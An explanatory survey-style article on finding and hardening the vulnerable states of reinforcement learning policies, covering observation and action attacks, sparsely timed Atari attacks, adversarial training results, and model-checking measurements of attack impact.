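# Finding and Hardening the Vulnerable States of a Reinforcement Learning Policy with Simulated Attacks

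## Policies, attacks and what makes a state vulnerable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games, drive simulated cars, move robots and regulate voltage in power networks. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation.

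A policy that scores well on average can still fail badly under attack. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked an agent that won every point in the Atari game Pong. When they changed each pixel on its screen by at most 0.0002, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent lost every point. The harm a single wrong move does depends heavily on the state. In Pong, a wrong move usually does no harm while the ball is flying away from the paddle, but it loses the point just before the ball arrives. It therefore makes sense to find the vulnerable states first and then concentrate retraining, or protection while the agent runs, on them.

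### States, actions and their values

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. It also includes a rule for drawing the starting state and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

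In the draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give navigation as perhaps the simplest example. The state is a robot's location and the actions are single steps north, south, east or west. The reward is 1 on reaching a goal and 0 until then. The return of an episode is its total reward, discounted here by a factor γ per step, so a policy that needs *d* steps to reach the goal earns γ to the power *d*. The version used here sets γ to 0.9 and adds an invented hazard, an open stairwell that ends the episode with no reward.

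Suppose the robot is on square X, three steps from the goal, and its policy takes it straight there. Its expected return is 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the value of X under this policy. A sidestep would put the robot on square Y, next to the stairwell and four steps from the goal. Reaching the goal would then take five steps in total, for a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. This is the Q-value of sidestepping at X, which is the expected return from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so sidestepping at X has an advantage of −0.139. The value of Y is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and stepping into the stairwell from there has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.656.

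A state-action pair is a state together with an action taken in it, such as "on Y, step into the stairwell". Much of the work on weak states is a search for pairs that an attacker can bring about and that have very negative advantages.

### Where an attacker can interfere

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by the part of the system the attacker tampers with: observations, environment, actions, rewards or the model itself. Some attacks happen during training, such as falsifying rewards so that the agent learns the wrong thing. A finished policy has four main points of attack, and "targeting a state-action pair" means something different at each.

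An observation attack changes what the agent perceives but not the true state. The attacker can normally change the observation only within limits, which *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) expresses as a set of admissible false states around each true one, typically those within some fixed distance. To target the pair (*s*, *a*), the attacker searches that set for a false observation at which the policy picks *a*. If none exists, the attacker cannot induce the pair, however harmful it would be. Sun and colleagues use one program to learn, by reinforcement learning, which action to induce in each state, and another to compute the false image that induces it.

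In an action attack, the agent sees the true state and chooses normally, but the attacker overrides the chosen action, such as a motor command, either within a small distance of it or with a small probability. The attacker can target (*s*, *a*) directly by waiting for *s* and substituting *a*. Sun and colleagues point out that both kinds of attack effectively replace the agent's policy with a different one. If the agent in state *s* sees *s′*, it behaves like an unattacked agent whose policy in *s* is the original policy's in *s′*. They also warn that an agent hardened against false observations may still fail against an action attack, since the two attack budgets allow different replacement policies.

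In an attack on the starting state, the attacker, or a tester playing that part, places the agent in a state it would seldom reach by itself, then lets the policy run without forcing any action. The policy itself chooses the harmful action *a* in *s*, so targeting the pair means finding such an *s* and starting the agent there.

The last route is through an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker controls the other player in simulated robot contests and trains it against a fixed victim whose inner workings it cannot see. The trained opponents fell to the ground in contorted positions rather than learning to run or block well, and the sight of them disrupted the victim's network. The attacker cannot pick *s* and *a* separately here. It has to use its own legal moves to create a situation in which the victim chooses badly. The method's appeal is its realism. *Neutral Agent-based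 Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that reading and overwriting a victim's observations or rewards is highly impractical, whereas anyone may join a shared environment. That objection matters less when the attacker is the developer's own test program, which can overwrite anything in a simulator, but it is relevant to how much a weakness found by overwriting matters after release.

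Any of these four can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action without aiming for a particular alternative, while a targeted attack aims for one specific action or outcome. An attacker may also intervene at every step or only at a few chosen steps.

### Critical states and vulnerable states

A state is critical when the choice of action there strongly affects the outcome. It is vulnerable when a feasible attack can change the action and thereby worsen the outcome. Square Y is critical, but it is not vulnerable to a given attacker if the policy there turns away from the stairwell under every false observation within that attacker's budget. It may become vulnerable if the budget doubles. Vulnerability therefore depends on the attacker and its means as well as on the task and the policy, whereas criticality depends only on the last two.

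Critical states are easily confused with vulnerable ones. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) train an opponent to disturb a victim and focus its training on certain states. They label a state critical if replacing the victim's action with a random one sharply lowers performance, and they search for a limited number of such states that together reduce the return the most. They also call these the victim's "most vulnerable states", but the test cannot establish this because it replaces the victim's actions directly, while their attacker can only move its own body around the arena. The confusion does little damage in their method because the opponent then trains at the marked states and discovers there what it can influence. Someone who used the same list to decide where to retrain a policy could end up working on states that no attacker can affect.

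Random replacement also measures the average loss across actions, whereas a targeted attacker would pick the worst one. Atari games have up to 18 actions. Suppose that in one state, one of the 18 lowers the score by 90 points and the others don't lower it at all. A random replacement there loses 5 points on average. In a second state, where each of 17 wrong actions loses 10 points, the average is 9.4. The second state looks nearly twice as vulnerable, although an attacker could take at most 10 points there in one move, compared with 90 in the first.

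### What a changed action costs

To compare weak states one needs a way of dividing the total damage of an attack among the states where it happened. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one, now known as the performance difference lemma. They wanted it for improving policies, but it holds for any two policies in the same environment, so one of them may as well be the normal policy π and the other the policy π̃ that the agent in effect follows under attack. For episodes of fixed length without discounting, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) writes it as an explicit sum. In the present notation:

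$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)=\sum_{t}\sum_{s} d_t^{\tilde\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The left side is the loss, the normal expected return minus the expected return under attack. On the right side, the first factor is the probability that the *attacked* agent is in state *s* at step *t*, the bracketed term is the change in each action's probability, and the last factor is the normal Q-value. The inner sum is the negative of the average advantage of the attacked agent's actions. With discounting, the formula has the same form, but later visits count for less.

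The proof is short and explains the odd mixture of attacked visits with normal Q-values. Follow one attacked episode. At each step, take the reward received, add the return that the normal policy would expect from the next state, and subtract what it would have expected from the present one:

$$\sum_{t}\big[r_t+V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\big]=\sum_t r_t - V_0^{\pi}(s_0)$$

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward the attacked agent collected minus the normal policy's expected reward from the start. On average, each bracket on the left is the advantage of the action taken. The sum covers the states the attacked agent visited, because that is where it gained or lost reward.

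If an attacker forces the robot to sidestep at X and then step into the stairwell at Y, the robot earns nothing and loses the full 0.729. The lemma attributes 0.139 of this loss to X and 0.590 to Y (0.656 before one step of discounting). Using the normal policy's visits instead would leave out Y, because the unattacked robot never stands there, and the estimated loss would be 0.139, less than a fifth of the true loss.

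Normal visits can be used if they are paired with the attacked policy's Q-values. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) states the lemma in two forms, and the second uses this pairing. With an attacker waiting at Y, the sidestep at X is worth 0, so the second form assigns the full 0.729 to X. Both forms are exact. The error comes from combining normal visits with normal Q-values, which is tempting because a developer can compute both without simulating any attack.

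Sometimes the combination is a deliberate approximation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses it for training, where each new policy stays close to the last and the visits hardly change. Jiang and colleagues use the same approximation in their search because the return under attack depends on future states in a way that is hard to optimise directly. They re-centre it on the latest attacked policy at every round, which updates the visit counts to reflect the attack, whereas a single estimate made from the normal policy lacks this correction.

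Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a related shortcut in earlier targeted attacks, which assume that Q-values under attack stay close to the normal ones. They built a small grid world to show what an attacker misses by ignoring the rest of the route. The best and worst paths both cross a certain square and leave it to the right. An attacker who disturbs every move pushes the agent off that square in another direction, which prevents the worst outcome. The most damaging attack leaves the agent's action on that square unchanged.

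Their own two-stage attack first trains a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then computes noise that makes the victim imitate that policy. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the victim's average reward was 5,861 without attack. An attack guided by the victim's own value estimates lowered it to 5,071, and the two-stage attack lowered it to −841 with the same amount of noise. On a two-legged walker, the figures were 4,491, 4,131 and −30. Poor value estimates may account for part of this gap. How much an attacker gains from planning ahead depends on the task. On several Atari games, the short-sighted attack already did nearly all the damage. In BeamRider, it cut one victim's score from 2,252 points to 150, and the two-stage attack cut it to 7.

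If the normal policy is mediocre, some actions have positive advantages, and the lemma implies that forcing the agent to take them improves its performance. Wu and colleagues report that manipulated observations in the game Space Invaders raised a weak agent's score close to that of a stronger one.

### Four invented states

The lemma simplifies when the attacker strikes at only one state, because the normal and attacked policies agree everywhere else and the bracketed terms there are zero. The expected loss is then the number of visits to that state per episode, times the probability that the attack changes the action, times the return lost when it does. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the agent enters each state at most once per episode, that rewards are undiscounted, and that the agent goes back to its normal policy after the bad action.

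| State | Visits per episode | Attack success | Return lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10% | 20 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 80% | 50 | 8.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 90% | 100 | 4.5 |
| D | 1.0 | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

Ranking by return lost alone puts C first, because a wrong action there loses twice as much return as one at B. The full product puts B first, because the agent is in B four times as often. D is open to attack in every episode, so it is vulnerable in the narrow sense, but it is far from critical. A, by contrast, is fairly important and the agent passes through it nearly every time, but the attacker can seldom exploit it.

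Suppose the developer retrains the policy at B and cuts the attack's success rate there from 80% to 10%. The loss at B falls from 8 to 1, but the loss at C is still 4.5. An attacker who is free to choose will now choose C, so the repair reduces the worst single-state loss only from 8 to 4.5.

So far, normal and attacked visit counts are the same, because the attacker does nothing until the agent arrives and the agent does not come back. If the attacker also interferes earlier and steers the agent so that it enters C 0.5 times per episode, the loss at C becomes 0.5 × 90% × 100 = 45, ten times the earlier figure and more than five times the loss at B before its repair. The steering moves add their own terms to the sum, but these may be close to zero. The normal policy handles C correctly, so walking towards C loses almost nothing in normal Q-value. A ranking built on unattacked episodes would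 therefore put C too low and miss the steering states altogether.

Kakade and Langford described the same problem when comparing a trained policy with the best one, and called it a "measure mismatch". Their bound on how much worse the trained policy can be includes the ratio between the two policies' visits to a state, taken at the state where that ratio is largest. For C, the ratio of attacked to normal visits is 10.

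### Simulate, locate, harden

Methods for repairing a policy at its weak states simulate attacks, find the states where the attacks do the most damage, and then harden the policy there.

The simulation needs a definite attacker, with a stated point of entry and budget. It also helps greatly if the simulator can start from any chosen state. At 0.05 visits per episode, a tester who wants to watch the agent in C 100 times must run about 2,000 ordinary episodes, or 100 if the simulator can start there. Kakade and Langford call this ability a restart distribution and give a more extreme example, a chain of 50 states in which an agent moving at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Restarting lets the tester measure the return lost at C with far fewer episodes, but measuring how often an attacker could get the agent there still takes whole episodes under attack.

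Finding the weak states means estimating some or all of the three factors. Rollouts are simulated runs of the policy from a chosen state onwards, and comparing runs with and without the bad action can measure the return lost. For instance, a method can try one attack at a time and rank the attacks by the damage they do. Repeating an attack at the same state gives its success rate there. Many methods estimate only one or two of the factors to save computation, and the four states show what kind of mistake can result from leaving out each factor.

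Hardening is any measure that reduces the damage an attack can do at given states. It can act on any of the three factors: the policy may learn to keep its action under false observations, to recover after a bad action, or to stay away from the state. A run-time safeguard might instead block certain actions there. The most common approach is adversarial training, which trains the policy while it is under attack or on situations that attacks have produced. Wu and colleagues write the aim as a max-min problem:

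$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}J(\pi,\delta)$$

The developer looks for the policy π with the highest return under the worst disturbance δ that the attacker's budget allows. Nobody can find this worst disturbance exactly for a large neural network, so in practice developers alternate between training an attacker and training the agent against it. The policy's robustness therefore depends on how strong those attackers are.

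Retraining can also lower clean performance, which is the return when nobody attacks, and introduce regression faults, which are failures in situations that the policy handled before. In Sun and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary agent earned a return of 7,117 when neither agent was attacked, while an agent trained with a robust method named SA-PPO earned 3,632.

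Whether a repair holds is a question for an adaptive attack: a new attack developed against the hardened policy, as opposed to a replay of the old one. A replay tests the policy on the false observations that its training has already dealt with. Sun and colleagues trained fresh attackers against several hardened agents, all with the same noise budget. SA-RL, previously the strongest attack, learns false observations directly. PA-AD is their own two-part method, which also uses knowledge of the victim's network. These are the average rewards on Ant:

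| Agent | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO (trained against SA-RL) | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO (trained against PA-AD) | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

ATLA-PPO kept about 70% of its clean reward under SA-RL but only 4% under PA-AD. Training against PA-AD recovered most of the lost reward, and on Ant it reduced the reward under SA-RL by almost nothing.

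On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the order of the attacks was reversed. The agent trained against PA-AD earned a reward of 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL, less than the 1,772 that ATLA-PPO earned under SA-RL. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal solution to PA-AD's search problem is the strongest attack within the budget. The PA-AD attacker trained on Hopper was not that solution, since SA-RL, supposedly the weaker method, lowered the same agent's reward by about a thousand points more.

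## Atari agents attacked at a few chosen moments

The first attacks on game-playing agents changed every frame. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues misled agents on four Atari games with small changes to the screen image, whichever of three algorithms had trained them. Such attacks don't reveal which states are weak, because they treat all frames alike. The same year, two groups asked how many frames an attacker could leave unchanged, and their answers became the first rules for finding the moments when an agent is weak.

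### Value and preference as guides

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, an algorithm whose network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. They first altered every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, which did little harm. Then they altered a frame only when the value estimate exceeded 1.4, hoping to disturb the agent when it was close to scoring. They altered about 120 frames per episode this way and did far more damage.

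The choice of action may not matter even when the value is high, though. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the value should be high because the agent is sure to win the point, and a false image can't change that.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the difference between actions instead. An episode of *L* steps has 2 to the power *L* possible sets of steps to attack, about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, so they needed a shortcut. Their strategically-timed attack computes the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions:

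$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

The attacker acts when *c*(*s*) reaches a threshold β, showing the agent a false image meant to make it take its least preferred action. In a Pong example, a false image at step 84, when the ball was about to arrive, changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent lost the point. A false image at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score.

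Lin and colleagues tested the rule on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, using agents trained with A3C and with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the attacks on Breakout, where a DQN agent scored 356 points when it was not attacked. Attacking every frame cut the score to 34, strategic timing cut it to 58, and Kos and Song's method cut it to 31.

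The preference gap is cheap to compute, since it needs only the policy's output and no simulation. But for DQN, Lin and colleagues first have to turn Q-values into probabilities, and they do so with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

They set *T* to 1, which makes the gap depend on the size of the rewards. If three actions have Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the gap is 0.32. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the gap to 0.99, although the decision is the same. A threshold that works in one game may therefore mark almost every state or almost none in another. WocaR-RL, a later training method, avoids a threshold by giving each state an importance weight.

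### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, tries to steer the agent into a chosen state after a set number of steps. The attacker uses a network that predicts future video frames from a series of actions. It samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target state, samples again around those, and eventually settles on the best sequence. It then shows the agent a false image meant to induce the first action in that sequence, observes the result, and plans again from there.

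Within 40 steps, this attack reached its target in more than 70% of trials in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, whose random enemies made the video predictions less accurate. The targets were states that a random series of actions had reached from the same starting point. The trials therefore measured how well an attacker can steer the agent, but not how much reward the agent loses as a result. Steering still matters for diagnosis, as state C in the invented table above showed.

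### Trying out short futures

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one that built PA-AD, replaced the agent's preferences with a forecast of consequences. At each step *t*, their critical point attack predicts the state that the unattacked agent will reach *M* steps later. It then goes through the possible sequences of *N* forced actions and predicts where each would lead, assuming that the agent chooses freely again after the last forced action. It scores each sequence by

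$$\mathrm{DAM}=\left|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\right|$$

where *s′* is the predicted state under attack and *T* is a measure of danger that someone has to write for each task. If a sequence scores above a threshold, the attacker carries it out. Otherwise it waits and repeats the search at the next step.

In the driving simulator TORCS, *T* is the car's distance from the centre of the track. One forced steering command is enough to cause a crash, but the effect takes a few steps to appear, so *N* is 1 and *M* is 3. The attacker tries 200 steering angles at every step. In Pong and Breakout, *T* combines the distance between ball and paddle with the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's edge. The attacker has to force two moves in these games.

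Sun and colleagues also trained an "antagonist", a second policy that decides when to strike and which action to induce. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, so nobody has to write a danger measure. These are the numbers of attacked steps that each method needed for a similar effect:

| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Strategic timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
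| TORCS | 1 | not reported | about 80 |

The Atari numbers seem to be per life or per point. In Pong, six steps made up 9% of the total, so the total was fewer than 70 steps, which is much too short for a game to 21 points. At two steps per point, losing a whole game would take about 42 false images.

On the same TORCS drive, the critical point attack favoured steps 105 to 135, near a corner, where the car is unstable, while strategic timing favoured steps 65 to 95, on a straight. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent earns more reward on the straight and so has strong preferences there, even though a single wrong move does little harm.

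The forecasts were also imperfect, correctly predicting whether a forced steering command would cause a crash 81.5% of the time. A developer can avoid these errors by running rollouts in the real simulator. The choice of *T* is a harder problem, because a measure of distance from the track's centre will miss any failure that happens in the middle of the road. Sun and colleagues tried predicted reward as a general replacement, but it became inaccurate over longer forecasts.

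### One pixel and six frames

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, reduced the area of the change as well as the number of frames. Their attacker sees only the policy's inputs and action probabilities. It picks frames by the entropy of those probabilities, scaled by the number of actions *m*:

$$\zeta(s)=-\frac{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)}{\log m}$$

ζ is near 0 when the policy strongly prefers one action and 1 when it has no preference. The attacker acts when ζ is low. Like Lin and colleagues' rule, this one is based on the assumption that a confident choice is an important one.

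Qu and colleagues tested agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel of the 84 × 84 image in frames with below-average entropy cut all four agents' scores by more than half. The attacker could set the pixel to any brightness, so the change in its value could still be large. In the most extreme case, the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535, and a DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six frames is about one per life. An agent trained with PPO also lost much of its score, but the same settings selected 27 frames for attack.

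### When the best moment looks harmless

All these selection rules except the antagonist either ignore what the attacker will do later or look only a few steps ahead. *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) gives a small example of what this can miss. An agent chooses left or right three times, and the attacker may reverse two of those choices. At the first choice, both directions have a Q-value of 0.81, so the preference gap is zero. Without interference, the agent goes left and ends with a reward of 1.

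The value rule and the preference rule both attack the second and third choices, and the reward falls to −1. A better attacker reverses the first choice, which doesn't lower the reward by itself, then leaves the second alone and reverses the third, and the reward falls to −10. The agent in this example has perfect Q-values, so better training wouldn't help the two rules. They fail because those Q-values are calculated as if nobody will interfere later.

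Yu and colleagues also prove that neither rule can lower the return of some imperfect agents. This result is weaker than it looks, because the agent in the proposition already follows the worst possible policy, so no attack could lower its return.

Their method trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and penalizes it by a fixed amount for each attack. They prove that this is equivalent to limiting the number of attacks, with a larger penalty corresponding to a smaller limit. On five Atari games, attacks at the steps chosen by the trained attacker lowered scores more than attacks at the steps chosen by the two older rules.

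### Early retraining

Kos and Song also retrained their Pong agent, adding either random noise or false images to every frame. The retrained agent withstood the same type of attack, even at strengths well above or below those used in retraining. Kos and Song warned that slower attacks, which optimise each false image separately, might still succeed. Their maps of which action the policy chose for slightly altered versions of a single frame give some support to this warning. After retraining, small changes to the image still switched the action, and the regions belonging to different actions seemed even more fragmented than before.

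In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), Behzadan and Munir attacked DQN agents during training, altering each observation with a certain probability. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) reports that the agents recovered and adapted, but that early defences of this type don't guarantee better performance under attack. Neither experiment focused retraining on moments chosen by a selection rule, so they don't show whether knowing the weak moments makes retraining more efficient or effective.

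### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Three recent methods also use selection, but they apply it to parts of the observation, states in a contest, and the perturbations themselves.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each observation consists of 34 numbers, including body orientation and joint angles. Their attack, STAR, adds noise at every step, and a trained mask network selects which numbers receive most of it. The mask concentrated the noise on body orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the robot's stride. STAR lowered reward by 33.9% on Aliengo and 45.4% on ANYmal, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the best competing attack.

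Zhang and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that an attack works better if it spreads the robot's visits over more states. The theorem relies on the sum of the changes in probability across all actions, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the attack. The theorem's condition therefore fails for any attack that changes the policy, and the theorem can't support their claim.

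They then retrained both robots under STAR and tested them against a range of gradient-based attacks. Aliengo's median reward stayed above 0.83 under all of them, compared with 0.65 to 0.8 before retraining. ANYmal's stayed above 1.0, whereas most of the attacks had previously pushed it below 0.95. This is good evidence that the retraining also protects against attacks it wasn't designed for. But these attacks had all damaged the original robots' performance less than STAR had, and Zhang and colleagues don't report training a new STAR attacker against the retrained robots.

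ARCS, a method by Jiang and colleagues, trains an opponent to disturb a victim, using a reward function written by a language model. Its selector marks between 20 and 40 states and resembles the mask networks that StateMask and RICE use to find the steps that decide an outcome. Jiang and colleagues tested the selection by forcing random actions in the marked states. In Kick-and-Defend, a simulated penalty shoot-out, the victim failed 48% of the time without interference, 51% with random actions at randomly chosen states, and 83% with the same number of random actions at the marked states. Across six environments, random actions raised the failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points at the marked states and by 3 to 6 at randomly chosen ones.

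The opponent gained much less from the same information. Extra training focused on the marked states raised its success rate by 3 to 7 points. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the opponent had already learned to exploit the victim before the extra training. Still, they fit the distinction between critical and vulnerable states. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain the victim.

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer, or AAT, also strikes at every step. He and colleagues use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate each perturbation from recent states, actions and earlier perturbations. They estimate an advantage *A* for each perturbation, meaning how much more effective it is in a given state than would normally be expected, and limit extreme estimates with

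$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}$$

The constant λ sets how strongly the formula shrinks large values. During an attack, the network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match it. AAT reduced the Breakout agent's score to below 7 points, compared with 58 under strategic timing.

He and colleagues also attacked Pong agents that had gone through adversarial training. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. TRPO, in the third row, is another training algorithm.

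| Agent | No attack | Simple attack, every frame | Strategic timing | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17.9 | 16.1 | 15.1 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
| A3C | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.0 | −6.8 | −8.2 |
| TRPO | 19.9 | 18.8 | 18.7 | −7.4 | −12.1 |
| PPO | 21.0 | 18.9 | 20.1 | −4.6 | −8.0 |

These agents would have seemed safe if tested only with strategic timing. Attacking more often would not have been enough to reveal the problem, because the simple attack failed even when used on every frame. PA-AD and AAT succeeded because they chose better perturbations. On an A3C agent hardened with a different method, however, PA-AD did more damage than AAT, lowering the score to −3.4 compared with −1.5 for AAT. All of these agents had trained against older attacks, so the results don't show whether training against AAT would protect them.

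### Few strikes, many places to strike

Protecting only a handful of states may not be enough, even if attacking six frames can ruin a game of Breakout. An attacker needs only one sequence of strikes that works, so the developer has to stop every such sequence.

Let *D*(*K*) be the largest loss an attacker can cause with a fixed number of strikes if it cannot strike in a protected set of states *K*. Sparse attacks show that with nothing protected, the loss *D*(∅) can be large even for a small number of strikes, but the developer needs a small set *K* that makes *D*(*K*) small.

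A race track might have ten dangerous corners, where one false reading at any of them makes the car crash. An attacker who can send a single false reading can still cause a crash after the developer has protected nine corners. On a second track, the only danger is a narrow bridge, and protecting the bridge solves the problem. Before any protection is added, one false reading is enough to cause a crash on either track, so the developer can't tell from the number of false readings needed which track the car is on.

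The TORCS results look more like the first track. The critical point attack needed only one step, which it could choose from about 30 near the corner. Strategic timing caused a similar loss with about 80 steps, most of them elsewhere. In Pong, attacking two frames is enough to make the agent lose a point, but the frames differ each time because the ball arrives at a different height and angle. The 20 to 40 states in ARCS aren't a count of the victim's weak states either, because Jiang and colleagues set those limits in advance. Lin and colleagues' 25% comes closer to a count, but they did not test how much damage an attacker could do in the other 75% of steps.

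However, random actions at randomly chosen states did little harm in the ARCS experiments, so the danger is at least unevenly spread. Weak states may also fall into a few kinds. For example, thousands of different Pong images show the ball about to arrive, and a network that learns to keep its action under attack in some of them may well do so in the others. Retraining on a small sample could then protect many more states.

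A developer can estimate *D*(*K*) in a simulator by restoring the agent's normal action in the marked states, letting the attacker choose again among the remaining states, and recording the loss as the protected set grows. On the track with the bridge, the loss would disappear once the set included the bridge, while on the track with ten corners it would stay the same until the set included all ten corners. Sun and colleagues, Qu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

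## CyberStrike: trying one attack at a time and ranking the damage

Most of the Atari attacks use a rule to decide when to attack, such as when the agent has a high value estimate or strongly prefers one action. A developer with a simulator can instead measure the damage by carrying out an attack, running the episode to its end, and comparing the result with the result without an attack. Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, did this with agents that play a small hacking game called CyberStrike. They built on an earlier method that calculates the effect of an attack exactly, without simulating episodes, as long as the environment is small enough.

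### Exact damage in small models

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, begin with a Markov decision process in which they know every transition probability. Fixing the policy leaves one action per state, and therefore one set of probabilities for the next state. The result is a Markov chain. For each state *s*, the probability *p*(*s*) of ever reaching a given bad outcome satisfies

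$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,p(s')$$

where *T* is the transition probability. In states where the outcome has already happened, *p* is 1, and where it can no longer happen, *p* is 0. A model checker is a program that builds these equations and solves them.

Suppose the robot beside the stairwell walks on slippery tiles. Its normal action on square Y takes it to safety with probability 0.80, leaves it on Y with probability 0.19 and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.01. The probability of a fall from Y is then *p* = 0.01 + 0.19*p*, so *p* is 0.012. If an attacker shows the robot a false observation whenever it stands on Y, it picks an action with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 for the same three outcomes. This gives *p* = 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, so the attack raises the probability of a fall by 0.613. The calculation doesn't require running any episodes, which helps with rare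 outcomes, since the unattacked robot falls only about once in 81 tries.

Gross and colleagues describe outcomes in a temporal logic called PCTL, which can express the order of events. For example, P(F≤100 collision) is the probability of a collision within the first 100 steps. Other operators mean "always from now on" and "until". One of their agents drives a taxi that has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. They could ask for the probability that the taxi finishes the first job and then drives around forever with the second passenger on board. Reward alone can't distinguish this failure from the other ways a taxi can do badly.

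Each attack changes one feature of the observation, such as the fuel level, in every state the agent reaches. Gross and colleagues compute the change with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts an input by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the policy's current choice less likely. The attack's property impact is the absolute difference between the outcome's probability with and without the attack.

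FGSM doesn't always find the worst change. Gross and colleagues therefore also list, for each state, every action that some allowed change to the feature could induce, and let the model checker choose among them to make the outcome as likely as possible. In a five-state example, the policy never enters state 2 by itself, and the check finds that adding 1 to the observation in state 1 alone makes it certain to do so. These are some of their results for larger problems:

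| Outcome | Feature changed | Impact with FGSM | Worst case for that feature | FGSM on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | "done" flag | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | obstacle position | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable power | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
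| Bankruptcy of a stock trader | selling price | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Changing all features at once caused more collisions and blackouts than changing one, but it never produced the endless taxi ride, because the agent has to do several things right before it can fail in this way. An exact measurement of one attack can still understate the risk. In the bankruptcy row, FGSM raised the probability of bankruptcy by 0.08, but another attack on the same feature raises it by 0.81. The worst-case check can also prove that an attack can't cause a particular failure. For example, no change of 1 to the "done" flag can make the taxi drive around forever *without* a passenger.

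Gross and colleagues then trained the taxi agent for another 5,000 episodes under the attack on the "done" flag. The impact of that attack fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacking any other feature rose to 1. They conclude that the retraining made the agent less robust to the other attacks. The result could be even worse, because property impact ignores the direction of the change. If the retrained taxi got stuck every time without an attack, and every attack except the one on the flag freed it, the impacts would be the same. The retrained taxi's probability of getting stuck without an attack would show whether this happened, but Gross and colleagues don't report it.

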